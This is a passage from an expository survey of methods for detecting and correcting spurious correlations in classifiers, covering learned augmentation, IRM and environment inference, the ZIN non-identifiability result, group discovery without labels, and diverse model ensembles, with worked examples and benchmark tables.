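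People also supply the validation score that the search maximises. In these experiments the validation images came from the same source as the training images, so the search looked for augmentations that improve in-distribution performance. TrivialAugment doesn't use a validation score when it runs, but researchers judged its lists of operations by their results on benchmarks like these.

Some searches instead look for changes that leave a trained network's accuracy high, on the reasoning that such changes probably preserve the label. Müller and Hutter describe one such search, Fast AutoAugment, which first trains the network on unaltered images. But if the network recognises birds by their background, pasting a bird onto a street will lower its accuracy. The search would then reject that augmentation, even though it could reduce the network's reliance on the background.

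### Learning how far a transformation may go

An algorithm can also learn the range of a transformation during ordinary training. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, call their method Augerino. Suppose the transformation is rotation, and let θ be the largest permitted angle. Augerino draws a random number ε between −1 and 1, rotates the image x by εθ, and adjusts both the network's weights w and the angle θ to minimise

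E_ε[ℓ(f_w(rotate(x, εθ)), y)] − λθ²

Here ℓ is the usual loss, y is the label, and λ sets the size of a bonus for a wide range. With several transformations, the bonus depends on the sum of their squared ranges.

Without the bonus, widening the range would not improve the training objective. A flexible network can fit the unrotated training images almost perfectly. Rotated copies give it more to fit, so the training loss stays the same at best, even if accuracy on new images would improve. As θ grows, the loss is flat at first, then rises sharply when rotation starts to change the correct labels, for instance by turning a 6 into what looks like a 9. A small bonus can push θ across the flat part but not up the steep part, so Augerino learns the widest augmentation that doesn't hurt the fit to the training data.

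Benton and colleagues tested this on pictures of two video game characters, each within 45 degrees of upright or upside down. The label depended on both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned to rotate the pictures by up to about 45 degrees in either direction, the largest rotation that keeps every label correct. When the label was the angle of a photographed face, the learned range shrank to almost nothing.

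On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for a fixed set of common augmentations and 90.6% for none. This required four augmented copies of each image at every training step. With one copy, it reached 92.2%, slightly less than the fixed set. In predicting a molecular energy level, Augerino reduced the average error from 52.7 to 38.3 millielectronvolts, but rotations and shifts that the researchers chose using their knowledge of the problem reduced the error to 36.5.

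Published results differ on how much tuning Augerino needs. Benton and colleagues report that the value of λ hardly matters, but Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, found that it did matter for partly rotated digits and that choosing it well required a validation set. They also point out that the effect of the bonus depends on how one writes the range, since the same bonus favours a narrower range if the adjustable number is 1/θ instead of θ.

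### The marginal likelihood

van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, use a different score that needs no such bonus. Ordinary training looks for the single function f that fits the labels best. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions a model could represent, weighted by how plausible the model makes each one before seeing any data:

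p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | θ) df

Here θ stands for the model's settings, including its invariances. To see why this can favour an invariance, divide the training labels into chunks y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. By the rules of probability,

p(y | θ) = p(y₁ | θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, θ) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, θ) × …

Each factor measures how well the earlier chunks predict the next one. The training data can therefore partly replace a validation set, and no data need to be held out.

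For example, suppose the first chunk shows ten different symbols upright, each with label A or B, and the second shows the same ten symbols tilted. A model with no invariance treats the tilted symbols as new and gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the probability of all ten labels is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A rotation-invariant model has already learned the labels from the upright symbols. If it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the probability of all ten is about 0.35. After training on all 20 pictures, both models could fit them equally well, but the invariant model's marginal likelihood is more than 300 times higher. If tilting a symbol reversed its label, the invariant model would give each correct label a probability of 0.1, and the probability of all ten would be one in ten billion.

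Van der Wilk and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a type of model for which good approximations of the integral exist. In a deep network, the integral runs over every possible setting of the weights. Immer and colleagues approximate it by looking only at the neighbourhood of the trained weights w*:

log p(data | θ) ≈ log p(data, w* | θ) − ½ log |H/2π|

The first term measures how well the trained network fits the data and how plausible its weights were before seeing the data. The matrix H describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from w*. The second term lowers the score of networks that fit well only with very precise weights. Immer and colleagues found an efficient way to compute how this score changes with the range of each transformation, so their algorithm can adjust the ranges and the weights together.

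On images rotated, shifted or scaled to test it, the method usually recovered the right transformation and range. On fully rotated CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 54.2% with no learned invariance to 79.5% with the method, compared with 75.4% for Augerino. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the same network improved from 74.1% to 84.2%. On some scaled images, however, it learned to ignore position instead of size, perhaps because it varied height and width independently, whereas the images had been scaled in both directions together.

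The method needs no validation data, but people still choose which transformations to consider. These experiments used six: shifts in two directions, rotation, scaling in two directions, and shearing.

### What in-distribution data cannot reward

These methods work when the training data show the symmetry. If the training set contains threes at every angle, all labelled "3", the data provide evidence that the angle doesn't matter. If a spurious feature always agrees with the label, the data provide no evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

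Suppose every bird in the training source appears among trees and every car in a street. A predictor that uses only the background makes no mistakes on any sample from this source, however large. A predictor that ignores the background can therefore never get a higher validation score on data from this source.

The marginal likelihood doesn't help either. However we divide the photographs into chunks, the background rule learned from the first few chunks predicts all the others. If shape takes more examples to learn than background does, the marginal likelihood will be higher for a model that uses the background.

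A policy search could still choose an augmentation that changes the background, because augmentations can improve the score for other reasons, such as preventing memorisation. But that improvement would not depend on whether the background is part of the task.

Augerino behaves differently because its bonus rewards any invariance that doesn't raise the training loss. In the earlier example of red circles and blue squares, if recolouring is the only operation on the list, Augerino can learn to ignore colour, since the network can still classify every image by shape. If the only operation is redrawing the object as a random shape, Augerino can just as well learn to ignore shape. With both on the list, it can use either one alone without raising the loss, but using both fully leaves the network nothing to learn from. If their bonuses are equal, the choice between them could depend on the starting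 values, so the problem is still underspecified. The person who writes the list resolves this by deciding which operations to include.

### Edits by generative models

Image generators and language models can supply information that the training set lacks, because they have learned from far larger collections of pictures and text. A generator can draw a bird in a street even if the training set contains no such photograph. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called ALIA. One model captions a set of images, and the language model GPT-4 condenses the captions into a short list of settings that doesn't mention the class of any object. An image generator then edits the training images to match these settings.

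GPT-4 chooses the settings, but the researchers had already decided that the setting should not affect the label. Which images receive captions also matters. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) uses captions of training images, whereas *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) uses captions of examples from the test distribution. The second approach requires someone to already have pictures of the conditions in which the model will work.

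ALIA first uses the image-and-text model CLIP to remove edits that obviously failed. A classifier trained on the original dataset then predicts a label for each remaining edit, and ALIA discards the edit if the classifier's confidence is at least its average for that class. High confidence suggests that the edit changed too little if the label is correct, or that it damaged the object if the label is wrong. But this second filter has the same weakness as Fast AutoAugment. If the classifier relies on the background, it may confidently label a waterbird on land as a landbird, and ALIA would discard a useful example.

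*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports that ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds by 7% over other augmentation methods. This figure is provisional because Dunlap and colleagues later announced that they were rerunning their experiments after finding a bug in how they saved models. In the new results, traditional augmentation outperformed ALIA on CUB, another bird dataset.

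Other researchers have automated more of the process. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022), prompts from a simple language model sometimes worked as well as or better than expert-written prompts. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* criticises ALIA for never using feedback from the model it is meant to improve, and reports better results with that feedback.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose patterns that recur in the training texts but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal includes short code that checks whether a text contains the pattern. A second language model later writes counterfactual edits. *CoBA* (2025) generates texts to counter several biases at once, including gender bias, and reports better performance both in and out of distribution.

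### Generating the rare cases

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) has the strongest recent results without group labels. The method uses CLIP to group similar training images within each class into clusters. On Waterbirds, these clusters largely separate birds on water from birds on land, without using background labels. The method then adapts an image generator to produce images like those in each cluster. It adds generated images, mostly from rare clusters, to the training set and trains an ordinary classifier on the mixture. Finally, it retrains only the classifier's last layer on a smaller generated set in which groups of similar clusters are equally common.

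The table shows how much each part contributed to worst-group accuracy. MetaShift is a dataset of cat and dog images, tested here on backgrounds absent from the training set.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generic generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With generated images of mostly rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
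| Original images, last layer retrained on the balanced set | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Generic images, made from prompts that named only the class, helped little or not at all. Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA came from the balanced set, which replaces the group-labelled validation images that earlier methods used to retrain the last layer. The full method did better on both datasets than Just Train Twice, even when that method used group labels for validation.

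Luo and colleagues also compare SAGE with other image-generation methods, some of which use known groups to guide generation or to select a model.

| Method | What determines the changes | Uses group information | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | A language model and image captions | No | 78.7% | 50.5% |
| SAGE | Clusters of similar images | No | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | Clusters within known groups | Yes | 88.1% | 84.1% |
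| DDB | Text-guided segmentation of the images | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% |

DDB also uses an ordinary classifier to prune its generated images. SAGE relies on the class name in each prompt to keep the label correct, and the description of its method includes no filter for bad images.

SAGE's success on Waterbirds is consistent with the argument about features that always agree with the label, because the training set contains some waterbirds on land. SAGE raises the estimated share of these rare cases from 1.2% to 12.5%. The MetaShift result is more surprising, because accuracy improved on new backgrounds even though the training cats appear with sofas and beds and the dogs with benches and bikes. This is possibly because more even coverage of the backgrounds within each class made any single background less useful as a shortcut.

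The method also assumes that every group of similar images deserves equal weight. A rare cluster might reflect an incidental background, or it might reflect a pose, lighting or habitat that helps identify an animal. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1% as worst-group accuracy rose. The size of the balanced set also matters. With two generated images per cluster on MetaShift, retraining the last layer gave 62.6%, less than ordinary training.

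Clustering works best when the spurious feature is easy to see. Luo and colleagues also tested SAGE on skin lesions, where the misleading features were hairs and gel bubbles. It scored 57.8% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This was better than the 38.9% for ordinary training with augmentation, but far too low for a useful diagnosis.

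## Can an algorithm tell intended features from spurious ones without help?

Methods like SAGE use exceptions in the training data, such as the few waterbirds on land. These exceptions show that the bird and the background are separate features, but not which one the label refers to. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm can determine this in general from inputs and labels alone, however many examples it has. Several algorithms still do well on standard benchmarks without group labels by relying on an extra assumption, usually that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one.

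### Two processes, one dataset

Suppose each image in a dataset shows a coloured digit. The digit's shape (X₁), its colour (X₂) and the label each have two possible values. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images, and colour in 85%. Half of the images come from one environment and half from another, but nobody recorded which environment each image came from.

Lin and colleagues describe two processes that could have produced these images:

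- Shape is stable. The label agrees with shape 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- Colour is stable. The label agrees with colour 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

In both processes, each feature agrees with the label independently of the other, so the shares in the table come from multiplication. For example, 75% × 80% = 60%.

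| | Both agree with the label | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape stable, environment 1 | 60% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Shape stable, environment 2 | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Colour stable, environment 1 | 68% | 12% | 17% | 3% |
| Colour stable, environment 2 | 59.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Pooled data, either process | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |

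The pooled images are the same whether colour or shape is the stable feature. ERM will use colour, because colour is right more often. In a new environment where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this predictor is still 85% accurate if colour is the stable feature, but only 10% accurate if shape is. An algorithm that prefers shape does badly if colour is the stable feature. An algorithm could keep both predictors and let a person choose, but it has no basis for choosing by itself.

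Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this example to any pooled distribution of inputs and labels from such a process. Another process always exists that generates exactly the same distribution but has different stable features, including some that were spurious in the original. Lin and colleagues call the direct causes of the label stable features, because the relation between a label and its causes stays the same when other things change.

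### Invariant risk minimisation

The example is easy to solve if someone has recorded the environments. The engineer measures how often each feature agrees with the label in each environment and keeps the feature whose rate doesn't change.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this idea into a training method for neural networks, IRM. They imagine a classifier for cows and camels that has learned to recognise green pastures. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and pastures is strong but varies, so the classifier should discard it. IRM looks for a way of representing the inputs such that the same classifier on top is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version minimises

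Σₑ [Rᵉ(f) + λ × (d/dw Rᵉ(w·f) at w = 1)²]

Here Rᵉ(f) is the average loss of the predictor f in environment e, and w multiplies the predictor's scores, making the predictor more or less confident. The derivative is zero if no small change in confidence would lower the loss in that environment. The number λ sets how heavily to penalise a nonzero derivative.

Suppose shape is the stable feature in the coloured digits. A predictor that uses colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in environment 1, where colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in environment 2, where it is right 90% of the time. It therefore has a penalty in both. A predictor that uses shape with 75% confidence has no penalty. The colour predictor has the lower average loss, though, so the choice between the two depends on λ. With the usual logarithmic loss, the shape predictor scores better overall only if λ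 is above about 19.

Environment labels are often available at first and then lost. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the handwritten digits used to make MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that MNIST's creators shuffled the writers together. Shuffling makes the training and test sets more alike, but it destroys the evidence about which patterns vary between writers.

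Even when the environments are known, IRM's guarantees require restrictive assumptions, such as linear relationships and many environments. In the DomainBed comparison, it clearly beat ERM on coloured digits only under the oracle rule. IRM also favours stable features, which aren't always the intended ones. If every hospital in the training data marks its sickest patients' scans in the same way, the mark is a stable feature, and IRM does not penalize a model for using it.

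### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover missing environment labels from the training data. Their method, EIIL, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model, and freeze it.
2. Split the training examples into two environments in the way that makes the IRM penalty for this model as large as possible.
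3. Train a new model on these inferred environments, using IRM or a method called Group DRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

In the coloured-digit example, the reference model classifies by colour. The split with the largest penalty puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then 100% accurate in the first environment and 0% accurate in the second, while shape is 75% accurate in both (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so IRM keeps shape and discards colour.

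This choice is correct if shape is the intended feature. But the pooled data are the same if colour is the intended feature, so EIIL will make the same choice and wrongly discard colour. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by building both versions of the dataset. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Learning from Failure, described earlier, trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one.

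| Method | Uses true environments | Shape intended | Colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM trained on the intended feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM did well on both, because only IRM had information that distinguished them.

On the version where shape is intended, EIIL did slightly better than IRM with the true environments, as Creager and colleagues had also found. The inferred environments differ as much as possible in how often colour agrees with the label, while the true ones differ only moderately. EIIL also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels. On a large dataset for detecting toxic online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%,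 but there the researchers tuned all the methods on validation data with group labels.

### When the spurious feature is easier to learn

EIIL works if the reference model has learned the spurious feature. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples that a briefly trained model gets wrong, depends on the same condition. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state it precisely. Let ρ be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let 1 − ε be the probability that the model's prediction matches the spurious feature. Then the share of minority examples, such as birds on the wrong background, among the model's errors is

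(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. Raising ε to 0.2 lowers their share of the errors to 17%. If the model has learned the intended feature, its errors may be unrelated to the background.

Garg and colleagues use this idea to build a tree-shaped classifier that repeatedly separates examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The branches for difficult examples received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA. On skin images, where harmless lesions often appear next to a coloured patch, these branches received only 47% of the harmless lesions without a patch.

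Creager and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. The coloured digits normally have 25% of their labels flipped at random, which is why shape is right only 75% of the time. When the researchers flipped fewer than 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did. ERM then learned shape and generalised well, but EIIL generalised poorly because it treated shape as the spurious feature. When they gave EIIL a reference model programmed to use colour, it did well at every noise level. So applying EIIL to a model that doesn't rely on a shortcut can make the model worse, and an engineer needs to know something about the shortcut to tell whether this will happen.

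The condition probably holds in many practical cases. People tend to use machine learning when the intended feature is hard to define, while spurious features such as backgrounds, colour casts and hospital markers are often simple visual patterns, which neural networks tend to learn first. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL worked better on Waterbirds when the reference model was not fully trained, and they suspect that such models focus on easy features like background colour.

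Success on benchmarks probably overstates how often the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. Waterbirds and CelebA became popular tests because ordinary models fail on their rare groups, so the spurious features in these datasets are ones that networks readily learn. In a task where colour is the intended feature, such as recognising some traffic signs, the easiest feature to learn may be the right one.

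### Groups from clusters and from influence

Other methods look for groups of similar examples instead of a model's errors. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) presents GramClust, which sorts images by visual style. It trains a network briefly and records how strongly each pair of its internal features occurs together in an image. These statistics form a Gram matrix, which captures textures and colours more than the arrangement of objects. GramClust then clusters images with similar matrices, treats each combination of cluster and class as a group, and applies Group DRO.

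On Waterbirds, GramClust's clusters matched the true backgrounds for up to 93% of the validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 85.3%, slightly above the 83.9% that Roburin and colleagues got from Group DRO with the true background labels. They suspect that some of these labels are misleading, since a photograph labelled as a water background may show mostly vegetation. GramClust helped less on a dataset with ten kinds of objects and several misleading backgrounds, where it raised accuracy on shuffled backgrounds from 71.9% to 73.2%. Group DRO with true labels reached 79.0%.

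Roburin and colleagues explicitly assume that visual statistics reveal the relevant environments. The assumption is plausible for backgrounds and image styles. But if an engineer wanted to classify fabrics by texture, the clusters could easily correspond to the intended feature.

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) groups validation examples by which training examples influence them. Its method, AUTO-D3M, estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer for each validation example. Within each class, it splits the validation examples into two groups along the main direction in which these influences vary. It then removes the training examples that most harm the model's performance on the group with the higher loss, and retrains the model. Jain and colleagues assume that a group worth protecting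 depends on different training examples from the rest of its class.

AUTO-D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds, from 45.9% to 83.8% on CelebA hair colour, and from 67.2% to 75.0% on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation is a spurious feature. The MultiNLI result, however, depended on the researchers' prior knowledge of the negation problem. They looked at several candidate directions and picked the one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

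On ImageNet, which has no group labels, the method also found, for example, that photographs of tench, a kind of fish, differ in whether a person is present, and that those of cauliflower differ in colour and in whether it is cooked. The algorithm can find such differences by itself, but someone has to decide whether they matter. Whether a person is holding the fish is irrelevant to its species, but a restaurant might want to distinguish cooked from raw cauliflower.

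### Validation without group labels

As the results for Just Train Twice showed, a method that trains without group labels may still need them for model selection. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) replace the group labels with the predictions of a biased model, which is a linear classifier trained on top of a network pretrained on the images without labels. They divide the validation set by true label and by the biased model's prediction, measure accuracy in each part, and select the model with the highest average or the highest minimum accuracy across the parts.

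This works on the earlier set of 1,000 photographs if the biased model classifies by background. The four parts are then 490 birds labeled as birds, ten birds labeled as cars, 490 cars labeled as cars and ten cars labeled as birds. A background predictor scores 100% in two parts and 0% in the other two, an average of 50%. A shape predictor that is wrong on one photograph in fifty, regardless of background, scores about 98% in all four, so the engineer will correctly choose shape.

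Now suppose the model assumed to be biased has learned shape. Its 20 errors define the two small parts, so the shape predictor scores 100% on the two large parts and 0% on the two small ones. The background predictor scores about 98% on every part, because the shape predictor's errors are unrelated to the background. The same procedure now selects the background predictor.

The validation score also fails if the biased model makes no errors, because all the examples then fall into the groups where prediction and label agree, and the score becomes ordinary in-distribution accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues use a simple classifier on a pretrained network as the biased model, partly to avoid this. On a set of corrupted images, their validation score had a correlation of 0.82 with balanced test accuracy under this design, and 0.69 when the biased model was trained in the ordinary way.

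They also train the final model to correct for the biased one. During training, they add a bonus to each label's score according to how common that label is among examples with the same biased prediction, so learning what the biased model already predicts does little to reduce the loss. They remove the bonus at test time. Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. Just Train Twice, with a group-labelled validation set, scored about the same on Waterbirds and about five points lower on CelebA.

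Their method helped even when some combinations of features were missing from the training data. They tested it on photographs of coloured objects held by a robotic arm. The task was to recognise the shape, and each shape appeared in only three of six colours in training. On a test set with all combinations, ERM scored 47.7% and their method 80.5%. Further experiments suggested that the gain came from pretraining, since the biased model did not recover the colour information well.

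When no group labels are available, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a simpler substitute, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. This measure can detect failures that are concentrated in one class. But in the set of 1,000 photographs, the background predictor correctly classifies 98% of both the birds and the cars, so the measure can't distinguish it from the shape predictor.

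No validation score can remove the problem entirely. Jain and colleagues note that the worst-group problem is unsolvable in theory without group information, because any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on the group made up of its own errors. They argue that an algorithm still has a chance of finding the groups people care about, since members of these groups usually have something in common, such as background, gender or age. This is reasonable, but a dataset has many such groups, and which of them matter depends on what the model is for.

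### How well do these methods do in practice?

The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after applying each method. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) works under the strictest conditions, since it uses no group labels and doesn't retrain the model.

| Method | What defines the groups or the bias | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | The split that a reference model fits least evenly | 60.3% → 78.7% | Not reported |
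| GramClust | Clusters of similar textures and colours | 65.0% → 85.3% | 42.4% → 80.3% |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | A biased model's predictions | 72.6% → 86.1% | 47.2% → 86.5% |
| AUTO-D3M | Influence of training examples | 57.9% → 81.0% | 45.9% → 83.8% |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | Concepts inside the trained model | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.4% → 53.8% |

The differences between methods are hard to interpret because ordinary training scores from 45.9% to 72.6% on Waterbirds, depending on the network and its settings. Still, four of the five methods come fairly close to the scores possible with group labels. Retraining only a network's last layer on validation data with group labels gives 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

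Some comparisons use group labels even for methods that are supposed to work without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how they would perform for an engineer without group labels. Roburin and colleagues note that EIIL reused settings earlier researchers had found with a group-labelled validation set. Deciding when to stop training early also requires such a set, and when they ran Just Train Twice on CelebA without early stopping, it scored 56.0% instead of the published 81.1%.

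Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harder conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation in both the training and validation sets. They ran the methods that need group labels once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which regions influenced the model's decision. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. The validation sets also had too few minority examples to select models reliably. These conditions resemble medical imaging more closely than Waterbirds does, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well the methods would work in such uses.

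### Using the time and place of each example

An engineer without environment labels may still know when or where each example was collected. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to environments using only this kind of side data, called Z. It chooses the assignment that makes the current predictor's features look as unstable as possible, and trains the predictor to use features that remain stable under every assignment ρ could make from Z.

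They prove that this identifies the stable features under two conditions and some technical assumptions. H(Y | …) is the lowest possible loss when predicting the label Y from the listed information.

- For the stable features Xᵥ, H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every ρ. The side data must add nothing about the label for someone who already has the stable features.
- For each spurious feature Xₛ, some ρ makes H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) clearly lower than H(Y | Xₛ). At least one way of dividing the examples by time or place must change how that feature relates to the label.

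ZIN fails if either condition is not met. Suppose an engineer training a model to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays uses the hospital each X-ray came from as side data. If doctors at one hospital diagnose borderline cases more readily, knowing the hospital helps predict the label even when the condition of the lungs is known, which violates the condition on stable features. If all the hospitals use the same misleading marker in the same way, dividing the data by hospital will not expose it. The engineer has to know enough about how the data were produced to judge whether either problem is likely.

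The conditions also explain why EIIL has no such guarantee. It can use the labels to assign each training example to a group individually, so it can make any imperfect feature look unstable by separating the examples where the feature predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't. A division by date can't do this unless the feature's reliability changed over time.

In a simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, while the stable feature agreed 90% of the time throughout. Given only the date as side data, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, almost the same as IRM, which was given the true environments and reached 85.5%. ERM scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

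ZIN's results on real data depended on the choice of side data. In one experiment, models had to recognise land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude as side data and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues say it scored lower with climate because climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates their condition on stable features.

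In another experiment, the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and gender was the spurious feature. The side data were other labels, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one such label, ZIN did no better than ERM in the worst case (both 47.6%). With seven, it reached 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM, which used the gender labels. However, one of the seven labels was high cheekbones, which smiling might affect.

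### How different the environments must be

Environment labels are useful only if the spurious features behave differently across environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a number γ. Roughly, they take examples with the same stable features, compare the average value of each spurious feature between environments, and use the largest gap. In their main model, the label influences the spurious features to a different degree in each environment. If it influences them to the same degree in every environment, γ is zero, and no amount of data can identify the stable features.

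When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number of stable ones, and |E| is the number of environments. Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples, which doesn't depend on the number of environments but falls to a quarter if γ doubles. Three hospitals with a γ of 0.4 therefore need as many examples each as twelve hospitals with a γ of 0.2, or a quarter as many overall.

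A few diverse environments can thus be more useful than many similar ones, but only if the spurious features vary between them. The formula assumes that every spurious feature varies, but γ measures only the largest gap, so a large γ doesn't guarantee this. For example, two hospitals with very different scanners may still position their patients in the same way, and comparing them won't show that position is irrelevant. In the general case, the proof requires at least d − k + 1 environments to cover every spurious direction, though fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary together.

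In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that an algorithm correctly identified from 20% to 100%. The experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA are less informative because the settings that Zhou and colleagues call more diverse also had a weaker spurious correlation. ERM doesn't use environment labels, yet its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68% to 84%, so the weaker correlation may explain much of the improvement.

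### When the answer is hard to compute

Even if the data determine the stable features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that have a unique stable direction with as few as two environments. An exhaustive search would find this direction from a moderate number of examples, but the search quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. There are 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20, but about 41 billion ways to choose four out of 1,000.

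Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast algorithm for these problems would also solve the problem of finding a few relevant variables hidden among many. Their hardness result assumes that this second problem has no fast solution. Computer scientists have reasons to believe that similar problems are hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from the standard ones.

The result is also about the worst case, so fast algorithms can still succeed under some conditions, for example if the correlation between each spurious feature and the label visibly changes across environments while the stable features' correlations do not. Zhou and colleagues think that coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA roughly meet this condition, and that the subtler shifts in DomainBed may not. They suggest measuring how much these correlations vary before blaming the algorithm for a failure.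 If the correlations hardly vary, data from more diverse environments will usually help more than extra data from similar ones.

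## How little human input is enough to settle the choice?

No algorithm can tell intended features from spurious ones using inputs and labels alone, so some researchers have an algorithm find several predictors that fit the training data and a person pick one. Picking can take only a few labels. If two classifiers disagree about a photograph of a pigeon in a street, a single correct label shows which is wrong. At best, each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, so five labels could be enough to pick one predictor out of 32.

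It is harder to find candidates that differ in a useful way, because networks retrained with new random seeds often all use the same shortcut.

### Models that rely on different features

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues train several models at once and penalise them for relying on the same parts of the input. They measure reliance with the input gradient, a list with one number per pixel for how much the model's score changes when that pixel changes slightly. If two models have the gradients g₁ and g₂ on a training image, the penalty is

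cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁·g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²)

The penalty is 0 when the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles) and 1 when they point along the same line.

For example, the earlier model of coloured shapes computes ac + bs from the colour c and the shape s, so its gradient is (a, b). Any weights a and b that add up to 4 fit the training images equally well. Two such models have the weights (3, 1) and (−2, 6), and their gradients are orthogonal because 3 × (−2) + 1 × 6 = 0. Given a blue circle, the first model classifies it by colour and the second by shape, so one label for that image is enough to choose between them.

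A photograph has thousands of pixels, and most ways of making gradients orthogonal are useless. Two models could react to different isolated pixels and still give the same answer for every real photograph. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn how real pictures vary, and add a second penalty when a model reacts to changes that real pictures don't show.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a 0 or 1 from a house number, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. In the training collages, all four pictures match the label. In each of four test sets, only one picture matches the label, and the other three are random. An ordinary network used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% on the test where that digit matched the label and about 50% on the other three. The table gives the average over the four tests, using whichever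 model did best on each.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Orthogonal gradients, 8 models | 63.0% |
| Orthogonal gradients, 1,024 models | 71.9% |
| Orthogonal gradients and natural variation, 8 models | 76.2% |
| Full method | 85.4% |
| Training on data like each test set | 85.5% |

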